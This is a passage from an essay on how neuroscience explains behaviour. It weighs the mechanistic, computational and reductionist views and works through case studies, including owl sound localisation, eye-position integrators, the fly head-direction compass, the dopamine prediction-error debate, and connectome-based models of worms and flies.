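In this equation, θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and I is the amount by which its input exceeds the threshold. When I is positive, the neuron fires at a rate of √I/π. As I shrinks to zero, so does the rate, whatever channels the neuron has. This is a minimal-model explanation, which accounts for a pattern across many systems by showing which of their differences don't matter. Adding the channels back, in line with Kaplan's preference for detail, would hide the fact that the pattern doesn't depend on which channels a neuron has.

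A mechanist can accept all this and say it answers a different question. Thompson similarly distinguishes between asking why something happens in one case and why it happens in many. Someone looking for a drug to quieten one kind of Class I neuron would still want to know about its channels.

Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014) defends computational explanations on related grounds. In many parts of the brain, neurons respond roughly as if they divided their own input by the total activity of their neighbours, though different circuits may do this by different cellular means. Chirimuuta argues that part of the explanation is that the division codes information efficiently, since it stops a neuron from using up its limited range of responses on what its neighbours already signal. This is an answer to Marr's question about what problem a system solves and why. People can invent an efficiency story for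 almost anything after the fact, so the argument is much more convincing when the principle predicts a response that nobody has yet measured.

### Reduction to molecules

John Bickle, by contrast, would explain behaviour directly in terms of molecules. Mechanists usually explain memory in steps, in which molecules explain what a neuron does, neurons explain what a circuit does, and circuits explain what the animal does. Bickle (2021), in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, says that many experimenters skip the middle steps. For example, researchers who disabled forms of the protein CREB in mice impaired long-term but not short-term memory, and concluded that CREB was a component of memory consolidation itself. Bickle claims that once experimenters have tied a molecule to a behaviour, the explanation of that behaviour need not include circuits. He does not deny that circuits exist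 or that they help to explain other things.

Bickle's argument rests on how these scientists design and describe their experiments. That is good evidence that some neuroscientists think as he does, but weaker evidence that they are right. Bickle reports two objections from mechanists. William Bechtel worries that researchers will attribute too much to one molecule, as geneticists did when they claimed to have explained a trait as soon as they found a gene for it. Craver says that without knowledge of the larger mechanism, nobody can tell which of the countless molecular events in a brain are relevant to a given memory.

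Lang, Tononi and colleagues (2021) argue that we confuse causation with prediction if we assume that knowing what made every neuron fire or not fire leaves no other causes to find. A list of every neuron's firing might let someone predict what a system will do next without showing what caused what.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

Krakauer and colleagues, unlike Bickle, think researchers should usually analyse a behaviour before looking for its neural basis. A brain can produce many patterns of activity that play no part in natural behaviour. Different patterns can produce the same behaviour, and one pattern can serve several behaviours. Researchers who have only a vague idea of what the animal is doing therefore have little chance of telling which activity matters.

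An experimenter may restore or abolish a behaviour without learning how the animal does it. In the same way, if a child can't play chess because the pieces are too heavy for her to lift, lighter pieces will solve the problem, but nobody will have learned anything about chess. Krakauer and colleagues complain that papers often hide this by saying that a circuit "underlies" or "mediates" a behaviour, which only repeats that changing the circuit changed the behaviour.

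Krakauer and colleagues give mirror neurons as one example. These cells in a monkey's brain fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Some researchers concluded that the cells let the monkey understand what the other individual intends. But according to Krakauer and colleagues, the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything, so its understanding was the researchers' interpretation rather than a result.

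Research on learning to move provides a more positive example. When something disturbs people's movements, such as a force pushing the arm sideways, they gradually learn to correct for it. Careful behavioural experiments showed that this involves several kinds of learning at once, although it looks like a single process of learning from errors, which many researchers attributed to the cerebellum. Anyone looking for the circuit behind that single process would have been trying to explain several processes as if they were one.

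De Marco (2026) argues in *The ontological status of behaviour* that neuroscience once took behaviour more seriously. Ivan Pavlov found that dogs became persistently agitated or withdrawn when he tested them on stimuli they could not tell apart, and his successors followed such disturbances in individual animals over long periods. Later laboratories preferred quick standard tests, such as putting a rodent in water and recording how it swims. De Marco concedes that these tests made results easier to reproduce and compare, but thinks they encouraged researchers to treat behaviour only as a readout of something inside the animal.

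A reductionist could fairly reply that the researchers who studied CREB started with a molecule, used standard memory tests, and still discovered something important. They did not need a theory of how a mouse finds its way through a maze. But they did need the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which came from studying behaviour. Without it, they would have known only that some mice did badly on some tests. So some analysis of behaviour has to come first, but how much depends on the question. It matters most when one name covers several processes, as with learning to move.

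### What neuroscientists mean by "mechanism"

Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, found that neuroscientists use the word "mechanism" in three ways without saying which they mean. Sometimes it means small physical parts and the details of how they interact, as in the mechanism of an ion channel. Sometimes it means any system of causes, so showing that activity in one brain area affects another is enough to identify a mechanism. Sometimes it refers to things that are not causes, such as a mathematical property of a network or the brain activity that accompanies consciousness.

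How people define "mechanism" affects which research gets funded and published. For some of its grants, the US National Institute of Mental Health accepts only clinical trials that are "mechanistic". The official definition includes any trial designed to understand "a biological or behavioral process", which excludes very little. Journals reject papers for lacking mechanistic insight, but authors and reviewers disagree about what counts as such insight. The public may also take "network mechanism" to mean that scientists have found the cells responsible, when they may have found only that two regions are active together.

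Ross and Bassett ask researchers to specify what they mean by "mechanism". They see advantages in keeping the word for detailed, small-scale explanations, but warn against assuming that smaller parts always explain more. One compromise is to require parts, activities and organisation, but at any scale. An account of how several brain regions work together can then be mechanistic, provided that it describes what each region does and not just that the regions are active together.

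### Four standards and their scope

*What are mechanisms?* (Ross and Bassett, 2024) describes causes as factors that can control, predict and explain their effects. The cases above show that control, prediction and explanation do not always go together. Judging an explanation of the brain by several standards is therefore better than arguing over which philosopher has the right definition.

One standard is whether an explanation predicts new cases, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any old ones. Prediction is not enough, however. Balmer's formula predicts the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines and a barometer predicts storms, but neither explains what it predicts. Similarly, when statisticians say that a model "explains" variance in a recording, they mean only that the model predicts it. Still, an explanation that predicts nothing new is very hard to test.

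A second standard is control by intervention, which rules out the barometer. But the chess pieces show that people can control an outcome without understanding it, so a third standard is to describe the mechanism and its parts. Such a description can still leave out what the parts are for. For example, a complete account of the gears in a cash register might never mention adding up prices. A fourth standard is therefore to explain what the system computes and why.

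An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others, as the Hodgkin-Huxley model does:

| Standard | What to ask | The Hodgkin-Huxley model in 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Does it give the right answer in cases that nobody used to build it? | Yes, including the approximate speed of a travelling spike |
| Control | Does it say what would happen if someone changed a part? | Yes for voltages and ion concentrations, no for channel proteins |
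| Mechanism | Does it identify the real parts and what they do? | It identifies the ions but not the gates |
| Computation | Does it say what problem the system solves, how and why? | No, since it doesn't cover what the spike is for |

Not every gap in the last column is a fault. Hodgkin and Huxley wanted to know how an axon produces a spike, and a theory of what the squid uses spikes for would not have helped them much.

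These standards mostly concern how a system works now. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* argues that a full explanation of a behaviour must also include the history of the animal and its species, because that history gives the activity of its neurons meaning. Asking why the brain computes what it does covers part of this history, since the answer is usually evolution and learning. But the woman's habit of drinking tea at her desk could explain her reach even if nobody knew what any of her neurons computed.

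Each of the four standards also raises the question of scope, the range of behaviours, conditions and individuals to which an explanation applies. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has a wide scope in that scientists have used it to derive the electrical features of many kinds of neuron in many species, but a narrow one in that it covers the spike and not the behaviour to which the spike contributes. Ermentrout and Kopell's equation applies to neurons with very different channels, but only near the threshold for firing. Thompson describes a possible trade-off in which more precise explanations tend to be less general.

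An explanation may also meet one standard in a wider range of cases than another. Suppose an experimenter silences a group of cells and a mouse stops freezing at a tone it had learned to fear. She has controlled one behaviour, in one kind of mouse, in one box. Her recordings of the same cells might or might not predict freezing in other boxes. She would need further experiments to show that the cells matter when the mouse hides from an owl, and different evidence to show that similar cells explain why a person avoids the dentist.

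## Behaviours that neuroscience has explained well

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening for it. When the owl hears a rustle, it turns its head towards the sound, usually to within a few degrees, and then strikes. Neuroscientists have probably traced this head turn from stimulus to movement more completely than any comparable vertebrate behaviour.

### How a barn owl locates a sound

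A sound from the owl's right reaches its right ear slightly before its left. For a distant sound, the delay is roughly:

delay = d sin θ / c

Here d is the distance between the ears, θ is the angle of the sound from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If the ears are 5 centimetres apart and the mouse is 30° to the right, the delay is 0.05 × 0.5 / 343 seconds, or about 73 microseconds (millionths of a second). A single spike lasts more than ten times as long. Close to straight ahead, moving the mouse by 2° changes the delay by only 5 microseconds. Real delays are somewhat longer because sound has to travel round the head, but the owl still has to measure very small differences.

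The American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested in 1948 how a brain might do this. He imagined a row of neurons, each of which fires most when spikes from the two ears arrive together. Fibres from the two ears run along the row from opposite ends. When a sound comes from the right, the right ear's spikes start earlier and travel further along the row before they meet the left ear's spikes. The position of the most active neuron therefore corresponds to the angle of the sound. The fibres can be short, because a spike travelling at 5 metres per second covers only about a third of a millimetre in 73 microseconds.

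Masakazu Konishi's group at the California Institute of Technology found this arrangement in the owl. In 1978, Eric Knudsen and Konishi reported that the owl's midbrain contains a map of auditory space, in which each neuron responds to sounds from one small area around the head. Catherine Carr and Konishi later recorded from the brainstem, an earlier stage of the pathway, where fibres from the two ears enter a layer of cells from opposite sides. As they moved the electrode deeper, spikes from one ear arrived later and spikes from the other arrived earlier. The cells fired most when the delay in the fibres cancelled the delay between the ears.

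Other experiments connected these cells to the head turn. Andrew Moiseff played sounds to owls through earphones. When he changed only the delay between the ears, the owls turned further to the left or right. When he changed only the difference in loudness, they looked higher or lower, because an owl's ears sit at different heights. Hermann Wagner destroyed small parts of the midbrain map, and the owls became worse at locating sounds from the directions those parts represented.

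Jeffress's scheme also predicts that owls will misjudge where some sounds come from. A pure tone of 5,000 hertz repeats every 200 microseconds, so a lead of 73 microseconds at the right ear is indistinguishable from a lead of 127 at the left. By the formula above, an owl could mistake a tone from 30° on the right for one from about 61° on the left. Konishi's group found that owls turn towards such phantom sources when a sound contains only a narrow range of frequencies, but not when it contains a wider range. Any method that compares the timing of sound waves could cause some errors of this kind, so the mistake is better evidence for the timing comparison than for the delay fibres.

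### Why the scheme does not carry over to mammals

Jeffress was trying to explain human hearing, and for decades many researchers assumed that mammals used the method he proposed. But David McAlpine and colleagues reported in 2001 that many of the relevant neurons in guinea pigs fire most at delays longer than a guinea pig's head can produce. These neurons can't each mark a position by firing most when a sound comes from there, since no real sound reaches the ears with the delays they respond to most. Their firing changes steeply across the range of delays the animal hears, so its brain could locate a sound by comparing the overall activity on the left and right sides.

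The source of the delays may also differ. In 2002, Antje Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition in the brainstem of gerbils and found that the neurons' preferred delays moved towards zero. This suggests that precisely timed inhibition helps set the delays in gerbils, as long fibres do in the owl. Researchers still disagree about the details in mammals. In Marr's terms, an owl and a gerbil solve the same problem, but knowing the owl's procedure and parts is not enough to identify the gerbil's.

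### How the brain holds the eyes still

When someone looks from one word to another, her brain sends the eye muscles a short burst of spikes that specifies how fast to move. The muscles then have to keep pulling, because otherwise the eyes would slide back towards the centre. The brain must therefore turn a brief signal about velocity into a lasting signal about position, which is mathematically an integration. For example, an eye that moves at 200° per second for a twentieth of a second has moved 10°, and the brain has to keep a record of that 10° to hold the eye in place.

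In fish, a small group of hindbrain cells turns eye velocity into a persistent signal of eye position, according to a zebrafish study by Brysch, Leyden and Arrenberg (2019), *Functional architecture underlying binocular coordination of eye position and velocity*. A goldfish has only about 40 of these cells on each side of its brain. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* reports that the cells' firing rates rise linearly with eye position and stay steady even when the fish can't see.

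The usual explanation is that the neurons keep one another active. A simplified equation for their activity, E, is:

τ dE/dt = −E + wE + input

Once the input stops, the activity fades over a time τ/(1 − w), where τ is how long it would take to fade without feedback and w is the share of the activity that the network feeds back to itself. If τ is a tenth of a second and w is 0.995, the eyes hold their position for about 20 seconds. If w is 0.9, they slip back in about one second, and if w is more than 1, they drift outwards. When w is exactly 1, the network can rest at any level of activity, so every eye position is equally stable. Theorists call this a line attractor because the resting states form a continuous line.

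Interventions support this account. After Stephen Cannon and David Robinson damaged the corresponding region in monkeys, the animals' eyes could still jump to a target but then slid back towards the centre. Guy Major and colleagues surrounded goldfish with a pattern that moved whenever their eyes were off centre, as though the eyes were slipping. After some hours, the eyes did slip, even in the dark. Apparently, the fish had used vision to adjust w, and the moving pattern had caused them to adjust it wrongly.

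This may be how the brain solves the main difficulty with a line attractor, which is its sensitivity to errors in w as small as half a percent. *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks* explores the problem using a model of 40 neurons. A line attractor also cannot correct small random errors, since each new position is as stable as the old one. *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* adapts a goldfish model to primates, adds noise to the neurons, and attributes to this noise the slow wandering of the eyes when a person stares at a fixed point. The model was made to explain why eyes keep still, so its ability to account for this drift as well counts in its favour.

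### The fly's compass

A fruit fly has a similar problem with its heading, except that the possible headings form a circle. The fly solves it with compass neurons, whose branches form a ring in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of its brain.

Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) held flies in place under a microscope and let them walk on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that turned as they turned. They saw a single "bump" of activity in the ring, which moved round as the fly changed direction. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* reports a measured width of 82° to 85° for the bump, a little under a quarter of the ring. The bump stayed in place when the fly stopped, and it kept following the fly's turns in darkness, with growing error. The bump worked like a compass, but a given place on the ring did not mean the same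 direction in every fly.

*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second set of neurons that moves the bump. These cells signal how fast the fly is turning. They receive signals from the active part of the ring and send signals back to a point slightly further round, with separate cells for left and right turns. When the fly turns, the cells for that direction become more active than the others and move the bump around the ring.

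Observing the bump could not show whether the ring maintains it or only copies a signal from elsewhere. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) therefore used light to activate compass neurons at a different point on the ring while flies beat their wings under the microscope. A new bump appeared there and the old one vanished. After the light went off, the new bump remained and moved as a natural one would. Theorists had predicted this behaviour for a ring attractor, a network in which neighbouring neurons excite one another and inhibition across the ring allows only one bump to survive.

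To test whether flies use the compass, Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues (2018) silenced compass neurons in flies that were steering by an artificial sun. Normal flies can keep the sun at any angle, such as to their left or behind them, and so fly straight. Flies with silenced neurons mostly flew towards it. The compass therefore helps explain how a fly holds a chosen course, but a fly can head for a light without it.

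Mammals also have cells that fire when the animal faces a certain way, and decades ago theorists proposed ring attractors to explain them. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* points out that these cells are spread over several brain regions instead of forming a ring. Researchers have found that the cells' combined activity moves through a ring of states, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between the cells. The fly's compass makes a ring attractor in mammals more plausible but doesn't show that mammals have one.

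### Dopamine and reward prediction error

Dopamine's role in how animals learn from rewards is the most famous of these cases and the most disputed. The explanation builds on a finding in rats that the psychologist Leon Kamin called "blocking". If a rat has learned that a tone predicts an outcome such as food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light. This suggests that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, not merely when two things happen together.

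In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method called temporal difference learning, which calculates the surprise at each moment:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The prediction error is δ, and r is the reward received. V is the value of a situation, meaning the total reward expected from then on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light comes on, followed a moment later by juice worth 1. At first the light has no value, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. With practice, the value of the light rises to 1 and the error at the juice falls to 1 − 1 = 0. The light now produces an error of its own, because it arrives unexpectedly and predicts juice. If γ is 0.9, that error is 0.9. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

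In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that many of the dopamine neurons Schultz had recorded in monkeys behaved like δ, the reward prediction error. They fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a signal that predicted one, did not respond to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way. It also describes how Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking in rats by activating dopamine neurons with light. When other researchers inhibited the neurons, the effect resembled that of a negative prediction error.

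Exceptions have also accumulated. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently. Dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned. The signals before each burst should have gained value, but the rats instead learned what followed each signal, even when that was another signal with no value.

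Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different theory, in which animals learn mainly by looking back. When an animal receives a reward, it works out what tends to precede the reward, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They ran eleven tests for which the two theories give different predictions. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average 12 seconds apart. If dopamine signals prediction error, the dopamine response should have been greatest at the start and then declined slightly. Instead, it grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

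Jeong and colleagues concluded that all eleven results favoured their theory. They admitted that some version of temporal difference learning might still fit the results, because a theorist can choose how the animal divides time into the "situations" that have values. They considered this freedom a fault because it makes temporal difference learning almost impossible to refute.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, replied with an experiment on 30 mice. Water followed an odour 75% of the time. Some mice then received extra water without warning, and others received the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups, the original odour now preceded only half of the rewards, so a mouse that learned only from what came before each reward should have responded to that odour equally in either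 group. But only the mice that received water without warning licked less at the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's.

The prediction-error formula can explain this if waiting has a value of its own. When water may arrive at any moment, waiting already has a fairly high value, so the odour adds less to it. When another odour always announces the extra water, waiting has a lower value, and the original odour still signals an improvement. To get this result, Qian and colleagues had to choose which situations the formula distinguishes, and their opponents had complained about this freedom. They therefore also trained small artificial neural networks on the odours and rewards alone, and the networks learned to distinguish similar situations without anyone specifying them. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint, though it does not cover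 the other ten tests.

The argument has continued. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) found that the looking-back theory fitted better in rats. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone predicted sugar water. The mice needed 94 trials on average when trials were a minute apart but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart, so the total time was about the same. The looking-back theory predicts this pattern. Standard versions of temporal difference learning do not explain it, because they treat the speed of learning as a number to be fitted.

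Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, preprint, January 2026) taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar half the time. They then stopped rewarding one tone until the mice ignored it. Mice that received no sugar during this period relearned the tone within a few trials once its reward returned. Mice that still received sugar after the other tone relearned it as slowly as if it were new, and 40% of them never relearned it. The theory had predicted this difference, because only a reward that arrives without the tone should erase the link between the tone and the reward. Silencing dopamine neurons when those rewards arrived preserved the memory. The type of neural network that had worked for the odours could not reproduce the difference between the groups. The results are impressive, but they come from the laboratory that proposed the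 theory, and other groups have yet to repeat them.

*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* presents evidence that bursts of dopamine also help to produce the licking itself. If so, changing a mouse's dopamine may change what it does without changing what it has learned. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the prediction-error theory substantially or to abandon it. The formula, which for years seemed to be the best part of the explanation, is now in doubt. Even if the theory were abandoned, the resemblance that Schultz noticed would remain one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

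### What the successes have in common

| Behaviour | Prediction | Control | Mechanism | Computation | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl turns to a sound | Yes, including mistakes | Yes | Yes, delay fibres and the cells that compare them | Yes, angle from delay | Owls and some other birds, but not mammals |
| Eyes hold their position | Yes, including slow drift | Yes | Mostly, though it is unclear how the feedback stays so exact | Yes, position from velocity | Fish to primates |
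| Fly keeps a heading | Yes, including the effect of a false bump | Yes | Yes, the cells and many of their connections | Yes, heading from turns and landmarks | Insects, perhaps mammals |
| Animal learns what predicts reward | In simple tasks, with many exceptions | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Many species, mostly in simple tasks |

Each of these behaviours is narrow and depends on a single quantity, such as an angle, an eye position, a heading or a prediction error. A researcher can vary this quantity and look for neurons whose activity changes with it. This would be much harder for tact or ambition. The relevant cells are also easy to find in each new animal. But accessible cells are not enough to explain behaviour, as research on the roundworm's fully mapped nervous system shows.

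All four cases also include decisive interventions, but this is less informative than it looks because control is one of the four standards a case had to meet to be listed.

Much of the brain may consist of circuits like these, and researchers may have reached the easy ones first. Such circuits may instead be unusual, and researchers did look for them. The Danish physiologist August Krogh observed in 1929 that for many problems there is an animal in which they are easiest to study, and biologists have followed his advice ever since. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the squid for its enormous axon. According to *A perspective on neuroethology*, many specialists in natural behaviour tell students to find the "champion" species for whatever they want to study. Researchers looking in birds for place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, found none in quails but did find them in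 tufted titmice, which hide food and have to remember where.

Choosing a convenient animal is good practice, but the resulting successes are a poor sample of behaviour. Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *‘Extreme’ organisms and the problem of generalization*, defend Krogh's principle as advice on how to approach a problem, not as a guarantee that the answer will hold for other species. A fairer test is whether an explanation also holds for other animals and tasks. The account of eye control extends well from goldfish to primates, but Jeffress's scheme does not extend from owls to gerbils.

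Dopamine is the most revealing case because researchers have spent three decades testing the theory beyond its original experiments. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly fits simple temporal difference learning in tasks that it can solve, and that problems arise when animals do something more complicated. So at least part of the theory's early success came from the choice of tasks.

Differences between brains also give reason to expect that other behaviours will be harder to explain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the wiring of a fly's brain varies little between individuals and largely determines what its circuits do, whereas learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex. Evolution built the fly's internal compass in much the same way in every fly, so it needs explaining only once, but a habit that a person acquired over years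 may depend on connections that nobody else has.

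## Complete wiring diagrams and simulated nervous systems

If wiring largely determines what an animal's circuits do, as it seems to in the fly, a complete map of the wiring, called a connectome, should explain much of the animal's behaviour. To make one, neuroscientists preserve a nervous system, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. They have done this for only a few small animals, starting with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

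### What the roundworm's map explained

The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, which have nearly the same positions and connections in every individual. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published its wiring in 1986. The biologist Gerry Rubin, who was a student in the same laboratory, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the group first bought a giant computer, realised after about two years that it was nowhere near powerful enough, and then traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the map still had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, and some later researchers filled it by assuming, without justification, that the neurons already traced were typical of the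 rest.

The map was useful even before White and colleagues had published all of it. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forwards after a touch on the tail. In 1985, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to identify a few neurons that might carry signals from the touch-sensitive cells to the muscles. The wiring alone could not show which of these the worm needed, so they killed the candidates with a laser and found that neurons called AVD mattered for backing away and neurons called PVC for moving forwards.

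Researchers hoped to explain much more of the worm's behaviour in this way than they have. In *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior*, Eronen and Bringmann describe one obstacle as neuromodulation, in which molecules released by some neurons change how other neurons, or whole circuits, behave. For example, the neuron AIA can be active when the worm is moving forwards or when it is lingering in one place, depending on whether the worm smells food. The same connections therefore do different jobs at different times, much as a microprocessor's wires do when it runs different programs.

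Eronen and Bringmann add that nobody can reliably predict what a worm will do from its nervous system, and that models based on videos of its movements predict better. They conclude that psychologists looking for theories of human behaviour should start from behaviour instead of neurons. The comparison with video counts less against neuroscience than it seems to, because a worm crawling to the left will probably still be crawling to the left a second later, and someone can predict this without knowing what makes it crawl. But the worm was supposed to be the easy case, and after 40 years researchers still cannot use its map even to predict its behaviour reliably.

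### Signals that the map does not predict

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel. They immobilised 113 worms, genetically altered so that their neurons glowed more brightly when active, then used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds and watched which others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many other pairs passed neither this test nor a separate test for the absence of a connection, so the true share is probably higher.

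For comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment from the map. They used synapse counts as connection strengths, estimated from gene activity which connections excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about timing. The pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to respond more. But across all pairs, its predictions had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

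The map does not show the connections' strengths and signs, so errors in estimating them might have caused the mismatch. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that the worm's neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid. A neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet when the researchers activated it, they saw strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the map, should hardly have responded. All three have receptors for molecules that RID releases. In mutant worms that mostly cannot release such molecules, the three responses shrank or vanished, and signals in general followed the map somewhat more closely. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons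 that seem to communicate only this way.

The genes added to their worms slowed the animals to less than a fifth of the usual crawling speed, even before anyone held them still. The simulation also rested on assumptions that could be wrong. The evidence from RID is more convincing because it hardly depends on the simulation. Still, Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by drifting molecules may suit a very small animal, and that in a large brain such signals could be slower, weaker or more local. Predicting activity from wiring may therefore be unusually hard in the worm.

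The measured signals also predicted better than the map which neurons are active together when nobody is stimulating them. Some researchers still simulate the worm from its wiring alone. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* links groups of neurons that synchronise in such a simulation to particular behaviours. These groups differ from those in Randi and colleagues' measurements, which include signals that the simulation leaves out.

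### The same rhythm from different circuits

A wiring map would be incomplete even if neurons communicated only through synapses, because it does not show how strong each synapse is or which ion channels each neuron has. The best-known demonstration that these properties matter comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles for grinding and filtering food in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed sequence about once a second.

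Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated this rhythm with a circuit of three model neurons and seven synapses. They had five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which differed in their ion channels. They also gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six. The number of possible circuits was therefore:

(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

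They simulated all of them. About 20% produced something like the pyloric rhythm, and about 450,000, or 2%, produced one whose timing matched measurements from real animals. Some of these circuits had almost identical rhythms although their synapses and channels were very different.

This is degeneracy, the production of the same behaviour by different arrangements of parts. It means that someone who records a normal rhythm cannot determine which connection strengths produced it. The other 80% of the circuits had the same list of connections but did not produce the rhythm, so a researcher who knew only the list could not have predicted whether a circuit would work.

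The percentages depend on which values the researchers chose to try, so they don't measure how much real animals vary. But David Schulz and colleagues reported in 2006 that the amounts of certain ion channels in the same identified neuron differed two- to fourfold between crabs. If the rhythm is normal in all of these animals, many combinations of values may work, rather than a single set that a better map could reveal. It would then be more useful to explain what those combinations have in common.

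### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation based on little more than the wiring in a slightly earlier version of the map, which had 127,400 neurons. Within limits, the simulation works well, which is surprising after the worm and the crab because the fly has hundreds of times as many neurons.

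They used one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron adds up its inputs, its voltage leaks back towards rest, and it fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Between spikes, two equations apply:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The effect of recent inputs is g, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the model these values, although real neurons differ a great deal.

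The wiring determines what happens when a neuron fires. Each neuron that receives its spike has its g changed by:

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues took the sign from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. By these equations, one spike through a connection of 20 excitatory synapses raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most 0.87 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to reach the threshold, so at least nine such spikes must arrive together to make it fire.

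Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275, to make the simulation work. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The simulated fly's response to sugar is not much of a prediction, because the researchers set the constant to produce it. But the response also depended on the strengths of the connections. When the researchers shuffled these at random, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

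The model is inactive until someone stimulates it. In each experiment, the researchers made chosen neurons fire at a given rate for one simulated second and recorded which others became active. They could also find out which neurons mattered by silencing them one at a time, which would take far longer in living flies.

### What the fly model's 91% accuracy covers

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments and found that 91% were right. By their count, 106 of these came from a single screen, in which they used light to activate one type of neuron at a time in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%.

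Answering "no" for all 106 types would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, so the model's 95% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Its positive predictions are a better measure. Of the 11 it made, 10 were correct, whereas 11 types picked at random would probably have included only one or two that lifted the proboscis.

Without the screen, the accuracy was 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. Most of these predictions were about which neurons respond to sugar or water, which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis, and which ones take part in cleaning its antennae. Some of the experiments were older than the model. For example, earlier work had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond to sugar, but predicted that only eight would activate MN9.

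Other predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e might attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, activating them inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop a response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated the same neurons in living flies and found both effects. They also found that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae hardly activates a particular cleaning neuron, even though 78 synapses connect them directly. The model had predicted this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the signal, which may explain the weak activation.

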